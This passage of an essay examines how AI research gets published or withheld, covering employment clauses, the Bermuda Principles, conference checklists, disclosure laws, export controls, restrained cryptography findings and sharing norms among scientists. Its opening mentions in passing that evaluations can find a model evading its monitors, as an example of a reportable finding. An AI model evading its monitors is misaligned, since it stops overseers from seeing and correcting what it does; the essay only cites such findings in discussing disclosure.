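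A right-to-publish clause could include the same rule about marking cuts. The company would give up little, and readers would at least learn that something is missing. But the rule suits evaluations better than research papers. A finding that a model evades its monitors can be reported without the technical detail, whereas in a paper about a training method the technical detail is the finding. Even in evaluations, findings and technical detail overlap, and a person who knew of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

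Evaluators also have a bargaining advantage that employees lack. A lab invites them in because it wants others to believe their findings, and a report that the lab controls is less useful for that purpose.

### When the employer answers with dismissal

An employer that objects to a disclosure can dismiss the employee who made it without suing anyone. In most of the United States, including California, a company can dismiss staff at any time for any reason that isn't unlawful, unless their contract says otherwise.

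OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about such a case. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an earlier statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said that they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was.

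The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers' joint letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

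Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can remove everything that seems sensitive and still break a rule about who approves the release, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose views it finds inconvenient. Nobody outside the company can judge which happened here without seeing the policies and the messages.

The clause sketched above would have helped only in part, because it covers papers and this dispute was about working contacts with outside organisations. But a referee who could see the material could have decided whether it was confidential, and a written procedure would have made clear to both sides what approval it needed. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the handling of their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, and a right to publish is little use to people who expect to lose their jobs for using it.

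### What a court could order

The researcher could enforce the clause, and so could any co-authors with the same term in their contracts. The lab in the running example has no contract with the rival or the rival's engineers, so it could not enforce the clause.

Courts find secrecy easier to enforce than publication, because a judge can protect a secret just by ordering someone to keep quiet. Judges also have good reason to delay a disputed paper until trial, since publication cannot be undone. The method may be obsolete by then, so a quick decision by an arbitrator would probably be worth more to the researcher than the right to sue.

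Damages are also a poor remedy. In *Joseph v. National Magazine Co.* (1959), an expert on jade had agreed to write an article for a magazine, which then refused to print it in the form the expert wanted. The English court awarded damages for the lost chance to enhance the expert's reputation, but would not order the magazine to publish. A researcher whose paper was never published might recover similar damages, but they would not compensate the people who would have learned from it.

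The most useful ruling would be a declaration that the clause covers the paper. It would require nothing from the company, and the researcher could publish without fear of a later lawsuit.

### How easily the two sides could drop it

Joshua Gans, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2017) model this bargain in *Contracting over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*. Scientists like to publish, but publication helps competitors, so the company and the scientist negotiate over pay and disclosure together. They can choose secrecy, a patent, a paper, or both a patent and a paper. In the model, patents and papers tend to go together because a patent already reveals much of the invention and protects it against competitors, so adding a paper does the company less harm. Patents on training methods are hard to enforce, which may be one reason AI companies have become more secretive than drug companies.

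A simplified model of the bargain shows the trouble with a right to publish. Let *b* be the value of publication to the researcher, and *c* the value of the advantage the company loses by it. Their combined benefit is greatest if the work is published when *b* is greater than *c* and kept secret otherwise.

Suppose publishing a paper is worth $100,000 to the researcher and would cost the company $5 million. If the company has the final say, it keeps the method secret and pays nothing extra. If the researcher has a right to publish, the company can offer $1 million to waive it, and both are better off if the researcher accepts. The paper isn't published in either case. The right makes the researcher richer but doesn't benefit the public, because neither side considers what the paper is worth to everyone else.

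The right would make a difference where this kind of bargaining fails. Some papers never appear because a reviewer is slow or cautious, not because anyone has calculated that secrecy is worth millions, and a default to release would get those papers published. Some researchers would also refuse any sum to stay silent about a danger. For a valuable training method, though, the company would usually buy the right back or not offer it at all. In *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021), Starr, Prescott and Bishara used their survey again and found that only about one in ten workers with a non-compete had negotiated over it. Leading AI researchers have far more bargaining power than that, but they may prefer to use it to get more pay or computing time.

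The contract could make the right to publish harder to drop by letting an outsider, such as a university that works with the company, enforce it too. English law allows this. Once the outsider has told the company that it accepts the term, the company and the employee generally can't cancel it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract allows them to. American law has a similar rule. This protection depends on the company being willing to bind itself, since it can choose not to name an outsider.

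If an employment contract doesn't grant a right to publish, the right would have to come from a law that employees can't sign away, like California's ban on non-competes. California's Labor Code also voids contract terms that give an employer inventions an employee made entirely in free time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business or result from work done for it.

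Germany has something close to a statutory right to publish, but only for university staff. Its Employee Inventions Act lets them disclose an invention in their teaching and research if they tell the university in good time, normally two months ahead. Employees of private companies have no such right and must keep their inventions secret while the employer still has an interest in them. The Act doesn't let contracts reduce employees' rights in advance, but once an employee has reported an invention, the employee and employer can make any agreement about it.

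## Publication required by funders, conferences and law, and where the state forbids it

A company can pay a researcher to give up the right to publish because only the two of them have to agree. It has less room to bargain with funders, or with conferences where its staff want to present, because they set the same rules for everyone. Governments can require disclosure by law or try to prevent it.

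### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories should put new DNA sequences into public databases, ideally within 24 hours, for anyone to use free. Few biologists worked this way then. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) quotes the genome scientist David Haussler on the earlier standard: "a successful investigator held onto their own data as long as they could".

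*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied a small worm, *C. elegans*, and had long shared unfinished results to check quality and coordinate their work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, took up human sequencing and argued for the same practice there. Other leaders of the project worried that it would go against journals' customs, spread poor data and conflict with national policies that encouraged patents.

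The agreement might not have been put into practice if its supporters had not controlled the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. By early 1998 daily release was formal policy. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned rules for publicly funded research that conflicted with this policy, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

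Daily release also lasted because it was useful to the laboratories themselves, and because anyone could check the databases to see whether a laboratory was complying. Scientists still worried about credit, since somebody else might publish the analysis first if they released their data at once. Between 1998 and 2003 the project therefore revised the principles several times to explain how others could use the data while being fair to those who had produced them.

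None of this bound anybody outside the project. Celera Genomics, a company founded in 1998 to produce its own sequence of the human genome, downloaded the public data, combined them with its own and sold access to the result. The silent rival does more or less the same, and no funder could stop Celera. The public project kept sequencing, and by 2003 it had released the genes that Celera had held. The economist Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%, even though they lasted two years at most.

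Journals and funders later extended the duty to share data to much of genetics, with weaker results. In *Who Shares? Who Doesn't?* (2011), Heather Piwowar looked for the data behind 11,603 papers on gene activity published between 2000 and 2009, and found data for only 25% of the papers in the main public databases. The share rose from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% by the end of the period. In 2021, Powell reported that scientists were still struggling to keep genome data free.

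Some of this is reasonable, since patients' genetic data can identify them. But the later rules also covered thousands of separate laboratories that didn't need each other's results every day, and a funder can easily overlook one missing dataset among thousands of papers.

### What AI conferences ask for

No two public funders pay for 90% of AI research, but a handful of conferences can set conditions for researchers because acceptance there counts for a lot in hiring and reputation.

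In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist about reproducibility, ethics and the effects of their work on society. Each paper should also come with enough information for others to reproduce its results. This can be the code, data or model weights, or a description of the code or of the computing power needed. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code but doesn't require it. For some years, the checklist template has allowed authors to answer "no" to the question about sharing code and data if they give a reason.

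A company could therefore present a new training method at NeurIPS and keep its code, data and weights private, as long as the paper explained the method well enough for others to reproduce it. This would be a decent outcome for the lab in the running example, because it wants the rival's explanation most.

Some researchers want conferences to ask for more. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on models that interpret satellite images and similar data. They found that 39% released no weights, including 19% that released code but no trained model, even though the sample is mostly academic work, where commercial secrecy should matter least. Without the weights, even simple disagreements are hard to settle. For example, two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for the same model on the same test,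 and readers can't tell why. Corley and colleagues, who count themselves among those who have fallen short, propose that authors release their weights by the time they submit the final version of a paper, or state what prevents them.

### Five conferences over ten years

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether conference rules work. The researchers took all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and excluded the purely theoretical ones. They then used a language model to record whether each remaining paper provided seven things, including open code, open data and a description of the hardware. They checked the model's output against papers that people had labelled.

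The proportion of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the proportion with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The proportion with open code, with or without open data, rose from 13% to 69%. A paper counts as sharing its code if it gives the code's location, so these figures include papers with broken links or incomplete programs.

The study also estimates that the share of papers other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, but this is much less certain because it rests on 22 papers that an earlier team tried to reproduce. That team reproduced six of the seven that shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). Coakley and colleagues applied those two rates to every year. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% used open data without sharing code, which gives 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%.

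Conference checklists don't seem to have caused the change. NeurIPS introduced the first in 2019, when sharing was already rising fast. Coakley and colleagues compared how quickly each of the seven items was increasing before and after each conference adopted its rule. The table gives the rates for two of the items, in percentage points a year.

| Conference and year of its rule | Open code, before | Open code, after | Hardware details, before | Hardware details, after |
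| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| AAAI, 2021 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| IJCAI, 2021 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| ICLR, 2022 (optional statement) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ICML, 2023 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Sharing rose faster after the rule in only 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, which is no better than chance. The test could miss a real effect, though, because the slope would look the same if a checklist raised sharing all at once and the old pace then resumed. Sharing also has to slow down as it approaches 100%, and ICML had only two years of data after its rule.

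The exception is the reporting of hardware details, which increased faster at all five conferences. Naming the chips used in an experiment does a company almost no harm. These results are consistent with a checklist mainly prompting authors to add information they had not thought to include, and having little effect where they had a reason to withhold it.

The figures on industry are the most relevant to the rival. The share of papers with at least one author from a company grew until some point between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the falling share doesn't necessarily mean that companies published fewer papers. Company papers tended to be worse documented than academic ones before 2018 and better documented from then on.

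Coakley and colleagues suggest that the two trends are connected. Company researchers may now submit mainly work that no longer offers a competitive edge, which they can document thoroughly. If so, industry papers can improve while companies become more secretive, because companies don't submit the work they most want to protect.

The main limit on any conference rule is that organisers can only reject papers they receive, so they have no leverage over a company that keeps its research secret. Stricter rules could even reduce publication if companies that now publish papers without code decided to publish nothing. Letting authors withhold material if they explain why, as Coakley and colleagues also recommend, avoids most of that risk but removes most of the obligation to share.

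### Public money and public computers

A funder has more power than a conference to require publication because it can make publication a condition of the grant before the research begins, but current rules rarely do this. Since 2022, American policy has required federal agencies to make papers from research they fund free to read on publication, but it doesn't oblige anyone to write a paper. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires participants to disseminate their results as soon as feasible, with an exception for their legitimate interests, including commercial ones. Under the American programme that funds research in small companies, the government generally has to keep the technical data it receives confidential for 20 years.

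Attaching conditions to computing time is a better model. The US Department of Energy lets outside researchers use many of its scientific facilities, including supercomputers, without charge if they intend to publish the results. A company that wants to keep its results private can often still get access by paying the full cost. This arrangement needs no new law. A public computing programme for AI could be more specific and require a paper, the code and a list of failed experiments within a year.

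A startup without its own data centre might well accept those terms. The largest AI companies wouldn't need to, since they have far more computing power than public programmes can offer. A company that took part could run its less interesting experiments on the public machine and its best ones on its own hardware. The funder could respond by requiring the company to publish all its work, but American constitutional law makes that risky. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use a grant to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

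A public funder can probably get the results it pays for published, but not much else. In genetics, the Bermuda Principles covered nearly all of the public project's work and none of Celera's.

### What the law makes companies disclose

A law can require publication from any company that wants to do business where the law applies. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 it has required them to publish a summary of the content used to train each new model. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that don't.

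Developers use the Commission's template for that summary to list the main public datasets by name, the kinds of licensed and user data, and the websites from which they collected the most text and images. The template doesn't cover how they trained the model. The Act does require most developers to document their training methods and main design choices, but they give this documentation to regulators on request, and the regulators must keep it confidential. The lab that invented the original method therefore couldn't learn about the rival's improvement from either document.

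Two California laws, both in force since January 2026, require AI developers to publish information. One requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The other requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, though they may remove trade secrets.

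These summaries might help an author who has released a dataset under share-alike terms, because a company may have to name that dataset publicly. They don't help anyone reproduce the company's work.

Lawmakers have required fuller publication in medicine. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results on a public website, usually within a year of finishing. Sponsors who fail to do so can be fined more than $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. At that time, the government had not yet fined any sponsor for failing to report.

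Even that record depends on a rule that sponsors register a trial around the time it starts, which lets outsiders count the missing results. Nobody registers AI training experiments. A law that required AI companies to publish their methods would first have to make them declare what they were working on, and they would object that the declaration alone helps their competitors.

They could also demand compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying. On that basis, a federal appeals court in 2002 struck down a Massachusetts law that would have led to the publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients. xAI made a similar argument when it sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law. That law requires only a summary of datasets. A law requiring disclosure of the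 full training method would be much more intrusive and so would face a stronger challenge.

Disclosure laws can also discourage publication. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that the Act's exemption for scientific research covers models that researchers use among themselves, but perhaps not models they upload for others. Under the Act, even a free model can count as placed on the market. Researchers who post their weights on Hugging Face alongside a paper, as conferences encourage them to, might therefore take on duties meant for companies.

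The risk is easy to overstate. Supply counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", although Wernick and Meding consider that phrase ambiguous. The Commission describes research before a product launch as outside the Act, and the Act has lighter rules for many open-source models. But a university group without a lawyer may not want to test whether the Act applies to it, and keeping the weights private is the simplest way to be safe. A paper that only describes a training method should raise no such problem.

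### When publishing could do harm

Publication is sometimes harmful, though every rule discussed so far treats it as good. A method for making dangerous viruses or breaking into computers can hurt people who had no say in its release, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and campaign groups, has issued six recommendations for researchers, research managers, conferences and journals on publishing AI research responsibly. Among other things, it wants organisations to consider possible harm early in a project, before a finished paper creates pressure to release it. It still expects full publication to be right in most cases.

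For the remaining cases, it sets out options between release and secrecy. Researchers can publish the idea but withhold the trained model, share the work only with people they trust, or release weaker versions first and watch what happens. They can also wait until a defence is ready, or announce a release date in advance, which gives others time to prepare and commits the researchers to openness.

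Partnership on AI points out that AI research often doesn't fit the usual comparison with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. If researchers discover how to make convincing fake videos, there is no manufacturer to notify, because the weakness is in human eyesight.

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it thought people might use to produce fake news. It published a small version in February and the full one in November. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* studied the episode through interviews with AI researchers and found that staged release depended on coordination within the field. While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, others, including an undergraduate, set out to reproduce it. Withholding, like open publication, therefore achieves little if only one organisation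 does it.

A duty to publish would need an exception for such cases, and a company could abuse the exception. Partnership on AI describes the danger of a firm that keeps research closed to protect its intellectual property and calls this social responsibility. But a rule without exceptions can also cause harm. Partnership on AI gives the example of a team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose funder insists on full publication. An independent referee with access to the work, like the one in the employment clause sketched earlier, could handle both problems. If a method only makes training cheaper, the referee would usually find the safety argument for withholding it weak, but not always, because cheaper training also helps people who want to build something harmful.

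### Export controls and sanctions

American export controls generally favour open publication. They restrict the transfer of certain technologies to foreigners, even inside the United States, but don't apply to technology that is already published. Research intended for publication is mostly exempt too, unless the researchers have accepted limits on publishing it. They can lose the exemption if a sponsor has the right to block the paper, but not if the sponsor only reviews it briefly to remove the sponsor's confidential information.

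The lab can therefore post its method for readers in every country. If the method were on the control list, the rival might need a licence to send its unpublished version to a single engineer abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this distinction to model weights, with a rule that restricted exports of the most powerful closed models but not of published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

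Sanctions, by contrast, depend on who receives a service, whatever the research is about. According to its *Institutional Eligibility* page, NeurIPS can't accept papers from anyone on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals (people and groups whose assets the United States has blocked) or from anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent them. NeurIPS treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that American law forbids it to provide to them.

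On 23 March 2026 the conference released a new handbook that briefly appeared to go much further, because it linked to a government search tool that covers many other restrictions. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the tool's database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them large telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers protested, and some refused to review papers. Baptista reported for Reuters that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for money to attend and said it would support other conferences.

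NeurIPS reversed its position on 27 March. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to exclude anyone the law did not require it to exclude. But in April, The Wire China found that some Chinese scientists were still turning down invitations to help run the review process.

The law may allow more than cautious conference organisers assume. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that had required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least say whether it had asked for exemptions.

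The wider reading of the rule would have been particularly bad for open publication because many of the leading open-weight models come from China. A conference that excluded a large part of the country's researchers would lose their papers and any influence over how they share their work.

### The cryptography request

The American government has few legal means of stopping a researcher from publishing. It can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and it can classify its own information. But courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

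In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, the American government has often preferred to request restraint rather than ban publication. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking service, urged the creation of a group of academics, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing them.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly for fear that China would steal it, but no report describes a legal order. It is unclear whether all of them paused. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,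 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it requested a pause.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. But they had restricted access to the results, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

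Anthropic had made a different choice only months earlier, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The paper described one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication endangered nobody and let other cryptographers check the work. The later findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

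This case also suits the computer-security model unusually well, because there are people to notify who can fix the problem. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Once the rest of the internet has done the same, the safety reason for secrecy will largely be gone.

Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for releasing the methods. Those methods may also include techniques for making a model better at mathematics, which either company would have commercial reasons to keep secret even if no encryption were at risk. If they followed Partnership on AI's suggestion and announced a date for publication, or at least for reviewing the decision, outsiders could later check whether the companies had stopped withholding the methods once the danger passed.

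## Reputation, recruitment and collective protest

The American government mostly asks AI companies for restraint in cryptography, because it can't easily order them to show it. Researchers can't order a company to publish either, but they can criticise it, refuse to work for it or decline to review its papers. This pressure needs no copyright, patent or contract. It helped change what Apple and Google DeepMind released, because both companies wanted something researchers could withhold. It does little against a company whose secrecy nobody notices, such as the silent rival in the example.

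### Credit for being first

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the unwritten rules that scientists expect each other to follow. One is that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community, so nobody should keep them secret. Merton later explained that scientists mostly obey this rule, even though they compete, because credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first (sociologists call this priority), and it is hard to prove that you were first without publishing. Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it until after Gottfried Leibniz had, and their supporters quarrelled over the credit for years.

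Economists later took up the idea. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, from technologists, who want income from their discoveries. The two differ mainly in how they are rewarded, and the same person can do either kind of work. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the priority rule as an incentive to disclose knowledge without anyone having to own it.

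The rival's engineers therefore have a personal reason to publish their improvement to the lab's method, and to do so quickly, since somebody else may find it too. Their employer has much less reason to publish, because its customers don't care who published first. If the rival doesn't publish, the lab also loses some credit, since nobody learns that its method helped to build a successful product.

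The priority rule rewards scientists for publishing finished work, but it can encourage secrecy until then, because sharing half-finished work makes it easier for a competitor to finish first.

### When mutual openness can last

*Sharing Among Competing Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) models a request for data or materials as a prisoner's dilemma. Each researcher does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both shared. Neither shares if they meet only once, but sharing can last if they expect to need each other again, because a researcher who refuses now may be refused later.

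A simpler version of this game fits two AI labs that decide each year whether to publish. Each lab's payoff for the year depends on what both of them do:

- *R* if both publish.
- *T* if it keeps its work secret while the other publishes.
- *P* if both keep their work secret.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. A lab that publishes while the other doesn't gets less than *P*. Suppose each lab publishes until it sees the other withhold something, then stops permanently. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's.

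A lab that keeps publishing gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. A lab that turns secretive gets *T* once and *P* every year after that, worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Publishing is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If *T* rises to 12 because a head start becomes much more valuable, as it did after ChatGPT, the threshold goes up to 9/11, or about 0.82.

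The weight *w* depends on how patient a lab is and on how likely the race is to continue. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins and the race ends, *w* can't be more than about 0.67, even for a perfectly patient lab. That is enough for openness to last when *T* is 5 but not when *T* is 12. If both labs know which year will be the last, neither will publish at all. Neither has a reason to publish in the final year, so neither has anything to lose by withholding the year before, and so on back to the start.

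Undetected secrecy also raises the threshold. If the other lab takes three years to notice, the secretive lab collects *T* three times, and *w*³ rather than *w* has to reach the original threshold. The labs then need a *w* of about 0.79 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. If nobody ever notices, which is roughly the silent rival's position, no amount of patience is enough.

When there are only a few labs, they can watch each other closely, and each knows that its own secrecy may lead the others to stop publishing. But having so few can also discourage sharing. Haeussler and colleagues also model researchers who present unfinished results in public and hope for credit. If only two people work on a problem, no third person can confirm whose idea it was, so the researcher keeps quiet unless the feedback is valuable enough.

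The model leaves out the effect on other readers. A lab that stops publishing to punish one rival also harms every university group that read its papers, because open publication can't exclude a single reader. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee openness either, because mutual secrecy is stable at any value of *w*. When every other lab is secretive, a lab that publishes gives away its lead and gets nothing back, so the norm is probably harder to restore than to lose. The model also treats each lab as a single decision-maker, although its researchers may want to publish when its managers don't.

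### What scientists will pay to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999; journal version 2004) measured how much pay biologists give up for the freedom to publish. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had more than one job offer, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across different scientists would give the wrong answer, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. The sample had 166 offers to 66 people, with an average salary of a little over $60,000.

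Across Stern's whole sample, jobs that allowed publication paid about the same as jobs that didn't. But among offers to the same person, those that allowed publication paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the average salary.

The estimate depends on about a dozen job offers that didn't allow publication, out of only 123 with usable salary data. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount became smaller and only marginally significant. Biologists in the 1990s may also have cared more about publishing than AI engineers do now.

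Still, if the result is roughly right, a company that forbids publication has to pay more for the same people, which gives it some reason to be open, though perhaps not much. A company with a thousand scientists at those salaries would pay about $15 million more a year to keep its research secret, far less than a lead in AI can be worth. AI researchers earn much more than Stern's biologists did, and it is unclear whether the discount grows in proportion.

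### How often scientists refuse to share

Surveys of academic biologists give some idea of how well the norm holds when sharing is burdensome. For a study published in January 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues received answers from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other scientists. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for information, data or materials behind published findings had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of the geneticists said they had refused anyone. Secrecy News' *Secrecy in Genetics* (2002) quotes the study's finding that 28% had been unable to confirm published research because they couldn't get the data.

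The 47% figure can make refusals sound more common than they were. Cohen and Walsh's *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* cites Campbell's study as finding that 10% of requests for materials in genomics were refused. At that rate, someone who makes six requests has a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶), if the refusals are independent. The gap between 47% and 12% is harder to explain. A few laboratories that receive many requests may have made many of the refusals, or people may be reluctant to admit that they refused.

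Younger scientists had similar trouble. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports on a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences. Of these, 23% had asked for something connected with published research and not received it, and 7.9% had turned down a request related to their own published research.

*Where excludability matters* (Walsh, Cohen and Cho, 2007) surveyed 507 academic biomedical researchers and found that 19% of their recent requests for materials had gone unfulfilled. In genomics the rate was 18%, up from the 10% Campbell found a few years earlier. About one researcher in nine abandoned a project each year because a request for materials or information had failed. Only about 1% had delayed a project because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned a project for that reason.

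Cohen and Walsh explain the difference by how hard it is to exclude someone. A patent owner has to discover the infringement, write letters and perhaps sue. Research communities are small, and colleagues who are sued may stop sharing materials and ideas with the owner. But a scientist who doesn't want to share a cell line can just ignore the email. Reputation therefore restrains aggressive acts such as lawsuits much better than quiet ones such as ignoring a request, and the rival's conduct in the example is quiet.

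The main reasons for refusing also fit the repeated game fairly well. Walsh, Cohen and Cho found that researchers with more competitors or a history of commercial activity were less likely to share. The effort of supplying materials, such as preparing and shipping a mouse, also mattered. Haeussler and colleagues surveyed scientists in Germany and Britain and found that they were also less willing to share where competition was stronger. Academics without permanent posts were less likely to answer specific requests, as one would expect if they put less weight on the future, though they may also just have less time.

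Sending a computer file is much easier than shipping a lab mouse, so AI researchers can rarely use effort as an excuse for not sharing. But they face at least as much competition as biologists, and many work for companies.

### Apple lets its researchers publish

Apple used to forbid its AI researchers to publish. In October 2016, press reports suggested that this secrecy was damaging its AI work, because the best people wanted to stay part of the scientific community and went elsewhere. That December, Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at the conference now called NeurIPS that the company's AI researchers could publish. Lovejoy's *Apple AI researchers will be able to publish* says the change was probably meant to attract talent.

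That same month, Apple released a paper on using simulated images to train vision systems, which won a best-paper award at a major conference the following year. Apple ended its publication ban without an organised protest, because enough researchers had preferred other employers that the ban was hurting recruitment.

Apple gave up fairly little because the change permitted publication but did not require it. Apple could still withhold anything that mattered to a product, as its competitors did. If the silent rival adopted the same policy, it might publish many papers and still leave out its improvement to the lab's method.

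### The pledge against Nature Machine Intelligence

In 2018 thousands of AI researchers organised against a new journal. The large scientific publisher Springer Nature planned to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following January and charge for access, in a field where most journals and conference papers were free to read. On the last Saturday of April, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, and others released a statement opposing it. The signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit for it, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018).

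They also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors a fee. In the statement, quoted by Techdirt, they saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in machine learning. About 3,000 people, most of them academics, had signed by 15 May, according to a *Science* report excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018). The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP noted that staff of Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM had also signed, but that Apple's name was missing.

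The journal replied that it could "co-exist" with free journals and connect different fields. The boycott failed to stop it from launching on schedule in January 2019 and becoming well established. But it hasn't become machine learning's "outlet of record", which was the signatories' stated worry. Papers from the field's leading conferences are still free to read, though they probably would have been without the pledge, so its contribution is hard to judge.

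An earlier protest had achieved more. In 2001, forty people resigned from the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal*, which charged for access, and backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The new journal was free for both readers and authors, as The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018) recounts, and it became one of the field's main journals. The protest succeeded because the editors did most of the work that made the old journal valuable and took that work to the new one. The journal boycotted in 2018 could find authors and reviewers elsewhere, particularly in neighbouring fields such as robotics and biology, where few people had signed.

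Signing also required little sacrifice. Like the breeders who joined the seed pledge, most signatories promised something they already believed in, and their careers didn't depend on a journal that did not yet exist. Google's researchers could sign without asking Google to give anything up, because the dispute was over who could read published papers, not what a company had to publish.

### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

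The closest case to the running example concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and other scientists adapted it for many purposes, including protein design. On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules, but DeepMind did not release the code with it. Scientists could use a website that allowed ten predictions a day and only a fixed list of small molecules, so they couldn't test AlphaFold 3 on new drugs.

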